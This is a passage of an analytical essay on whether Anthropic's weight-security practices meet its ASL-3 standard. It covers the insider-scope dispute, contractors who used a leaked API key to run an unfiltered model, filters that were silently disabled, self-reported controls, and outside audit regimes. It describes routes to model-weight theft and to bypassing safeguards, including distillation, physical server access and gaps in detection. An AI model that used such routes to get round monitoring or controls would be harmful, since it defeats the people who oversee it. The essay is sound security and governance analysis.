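An Anthropic employee first replied that the scenario was out of scope because the May 2025 revision had excluded sophisticated insiders, who on this reading could include people at partner companies. The employee later said that partners' staff were in scope if they had physical access to the machines but weren't authorised to access the weights, and that Anthropic was "highly protected" against them. The employee added that this was only an impression, that the decision was up to others, and that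 they didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

The two therefore agreed that ASL-3 covers an ordinary data-centre technician. They disagreed about people at the cloud companies who do have authorised access to the weights. The critic considered them outsiders, whom Anthropic had promised to stop, but the employee considered them sophisticated insiders, whom the promise did not cover. The critic at first feared that the employee's reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would have expected 50 to 100. After the employee's explanation, the critic lowered the estimate to hundreds, or perhaps only tens.

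The policy's wording favours the critic's reading. Its list of attackers mentions "internal employees", and it covers partners' computers under a separate criterion, which would be odd if partners' staff counted as insiders. The employee cited a definition of insider threats from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, to support a broader meaning. But the policy doesn't cite that definition, and the critic reported that none of the outsiders they had asked read the policy that way.

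The broader meaning is also a problem for the employee's position. Anthropic's footnote defines a sophisticated insider by access to "systems that process model weights", without mentioning permission to read the weights. A technician who can open the server cabinet has such access in the ordinary sense of the word. If partners' staff can be insiders, the footnote appears to exclude this technician, who the employee thought was covered.

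The critic may have dismissed too quickly another exclusion, which covers roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could plausibly be among them, since the exclusion depends on a group's capabilities and not on the attack it chooses. The critic reasonably objected that if companies like these count, many more than ten organisations would qualify. Outsiders can't settle the point without knowing which groups Anthropic had in mind.

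Even on the critic's reading, Anthropic is in breach only if the cloud companies' staff could probably take the weights. Physical access to a server isn't enough if everything on it stays encrypted. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a processor works on it, is designed to protect data even from the machine's owner. In May 2024, RAND urged labs to use it for weights, which they hadn't widely done. The critic inferred a weakness from physical access, and the employee said the weights were protected without describing how. The critic has the better reading of the policy, but neither of them proved whether Anthropic was complying with it.

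The employee offered to push for clearer wording. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic repeated that sophisticated insiders were out of scope but didn't clarify whether the term includes people at other companies. The question became more important in August, when Anthropic, according to ai.rud.is, warned that it was adding computing capacity from providers whose security varied in maturity.

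### The contractors' API key

In 2026, a few contractors gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, but not to its weights. They worked for outside companies that Anthropic pays to have model answers rated and labelled. In April, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that the contractors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, which they used to run Mythos Preview and other models outside their assigned work.

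The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available through it for about two of them. Anthropic shut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors didn't take weights or customer data or breach the company's core networks, according to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August risk report.

Anthropic's response took 90 minutes, but the discovery took two weeks and depended on an outsider's tip. The slow discovery should count for more than the quick response because ASL-3 relies heavily on noticing unusual activity, and egress limits rely on it most.

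Misusing a model through a key is still much less serious than stealing its weights. When Anthropic cancelled the access, the contractors could no longer use Mythos Preview, whereas a thief would have kept a working copy.

The distinction is less clear than usual here because Mythos Preview was running without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. For two weeks the contractors could use the model unfiltered, which is one of the advantages a thief would have. A key can also help with distillation. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic considers a distillation attack successful if it involves roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in areas such as coding, hacking or biology.

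The ASL-3 Security Standard concerns the theft of weights, so the incident doesn't show that Anthropic failed to meet it. The incident does raise the question of how the standard classifies contractors. They aren't obviously "internal employees", but they have more access than strangers, much like the data-centre staff in the 2025 dispute.

A larger failure on the same platforms is more damaging to Anthropic's assessments of itself. From May 2025, when the company first applied ASL-3, until April 2026, its biological filters blocked nothing on these platforms because a setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have flagged. During that time, about 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages and answers with its models there. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations, and its staff read the 62 flagged transcripts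 that didn't come from its own teams or from deliberate tests. They found no clear misuse.

Nobody stole weights in this case either. But for eleven months Anthropic believed that an important protection was working when it wasn't, and it published its first risk report during that time. It has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low, and it now considers other undetected problems of this kind more likely. The same caution applies to its statements about weight security, which also rest on its knowledge of its own systems.

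### What Anthropic admits about its security

The February and August risk reports contain the most useful public statements about whether Anthropic meets its standard, because they include limits as well as achievements. The February report describes a programme to protect weights "against most non-state attackers" and lists ten notable controls, some of which an outsider could test quite easily. For example, staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations even if the login details are valid. An assessor could test these controls by trying to use an account 61 minutes after logging in, and by using valid login details from an unapproved network such as a hotel's.

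Anthropic also wrote that protection against sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers would require "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". It thereby acknowledged that it couldn't reliably stop these attackers, which goes further than putting them out of scope.

Two months later, in a risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think the errors posed significant safety risks for that model, but said the standard of rigour they reflected would be insufficient for more capable ones. An organisation with all ten controls in place can still make errors like these in running them.

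The August report has the same scope and again lists ten controls. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which six. In February, the public text marked a redaction on only one, the rule that a second person must approve access to the weights. The increase could mean that Anthropic found more weaknesses or that it wrote more frankly for readers of the full version. Readers of the public version can tell that most of the controls have a limitation, but not what it is.

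Anthropic also expects the standard to become harder to meet as its models and infrastructure grow. It is restricting other ways to obtain or copy a model's abilities, by checking customers more carefully and making the model's answers less useful for training other models. Thieves blocked by these restrictions have more reason to go after the weights. If this is right, a lab could keep every control it had in May 2025 and still gradually stop meeting the standard.

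Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, was yet secure enough to stop state attackers. It is well placed to judge its own systems, but it presumably knows much less about its competitors'.

### The December 2026 assessment

In early December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says the newspaper cited security assessments and two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the report. The assessment concerns how well the companies would resist an attack. Newmoney's *Financial Times* notes that it isn't a finding of model theft.

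Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, says the two companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). She is now research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. She thinks that isolating systems, controlling suppliers and restricting employees' access would slow work on the models, and that labs need government help, including classified information about threats.

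Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem required cooperation between companies and governments. The fullest account of OpenAI's reply, *OpenAI και Anthropic* on the Greek news site Newsit, reports that OpenAI called the security of its models a core priority and said it had many layers of protection, some of which use AI. In these accounts, neither company disputes the rating or offers a different one.

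Protection against states belongs to the levels above SL3, although the press coverage concentrated on Chinese hackers. The words "or just below" matter for the threat from criminals and insiders, because a lab just below SL3 may have a gap that a crime syndicate could use. It is also unclear whether the assessors used RAND's short list from 2024 or the 262 controls it published in August 2026, and a lab could do well on one but fall short on the other.

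Two anonymous sources would be thin evidence on their own, but Anthropic's rating fits what the company had already admitted. Anthropic said in February that its defences weren't sufficient against sophisticated insiders. SL3 covers insiders with significant access, so the company probably wasn't fully at SL3. The rating is also compatible with Anthropic's claim to meet ASL-3, which excludes those insiders. Outsiders have less to check OpenAI's rating against, because its framework contains no graded list of attackers.

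### What other industries do

Other dangerous industries usually require more than a company's own description of its security. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in fields including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concludes that such a system needs a competent body to run it, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and consequences for failure. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common.

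Anthropic performs nearly all of these functions itself. If an outside body had owned the standard, the critic and the employee could have asked it whether a cloud company's staff count as insiders, and Anthropic would have had to accept the answer.

Mitch and colleagues suggest that under a government-run system, a developer would register its model and assess itself, then submit a security plan for its level of risk. Officials would review the plan, inspect the site and keep auditing the company. The developer would report incidents as they happened and risks every quarter. Government specialists would run their own penetration tests, possibly with resources closer to those of a serious attacker.

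Employees would also have a protected way to report problems. In March 2026, Anthropic published an expanded version of its own reporting policy, which lets staff ask informally about possible breaches of its safety rules. A company would find a report to a regulator harder to dismiss. If someone at a contractor had noticed the disabled filters, such a report might have revealed them sooner.

Mitch and colleagues compare this system with three less demanding ones.

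| Approach | Who checks | Main consequence of failure | Security they expect | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Government inspectors and testers | Penalties, suspension of operations, public disclosure | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Outside assessors | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Outside auditors and an industry committee | Loss of certification, public disclosure | Medium to low | Light |
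| Self-regulation with government help | Mostly the company | Market pressure | Low | Light |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and none of the industries they studied has quite the same problem as an AI lab. A nuclear plant, unlike a lab, doesn't need to give hundreds of people and programs routine access to its fuel. The government system is also designed to protect against hostile states, which may be more protection than a lab needs if its aim is to keep out criminals.

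Industry certification looks more promising for that narrower purpose. It would include a public register of the companies that passed and disclosure of those that didn't comply, neither of which exists now. But labs could refuse to join, and Mitch and colleagues warn that an industry body might lower its requirements to persuade them. Buyers and insurers could counter this by insisting that labs be certified.

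According to UA.News, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay of 30 November 2026 for laws requiring testing and audits by the government or licensed organisations, public reports of serious incidents, and independent assessors inside each company with the same access as employees. Such an assessor could watch how people approve access to the weights in practice over several months, which would reveal more than a sample of 25 requests. The assessor would also need freedom to publish, because findings that went only to the company's management would not help outsiders judge whether it meets the standard.

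Labs could publish much more without giving away their defences. For instance, a lab could report that an outside team of ten spent three months trying to copy decoy weights from the lab's systems and a partner's data centre. It could also report how far the team got, how long the defenders took to notice, and whether a second attempt failed after the repairs. These details would not reveal the egress limit or the location of the decoys.
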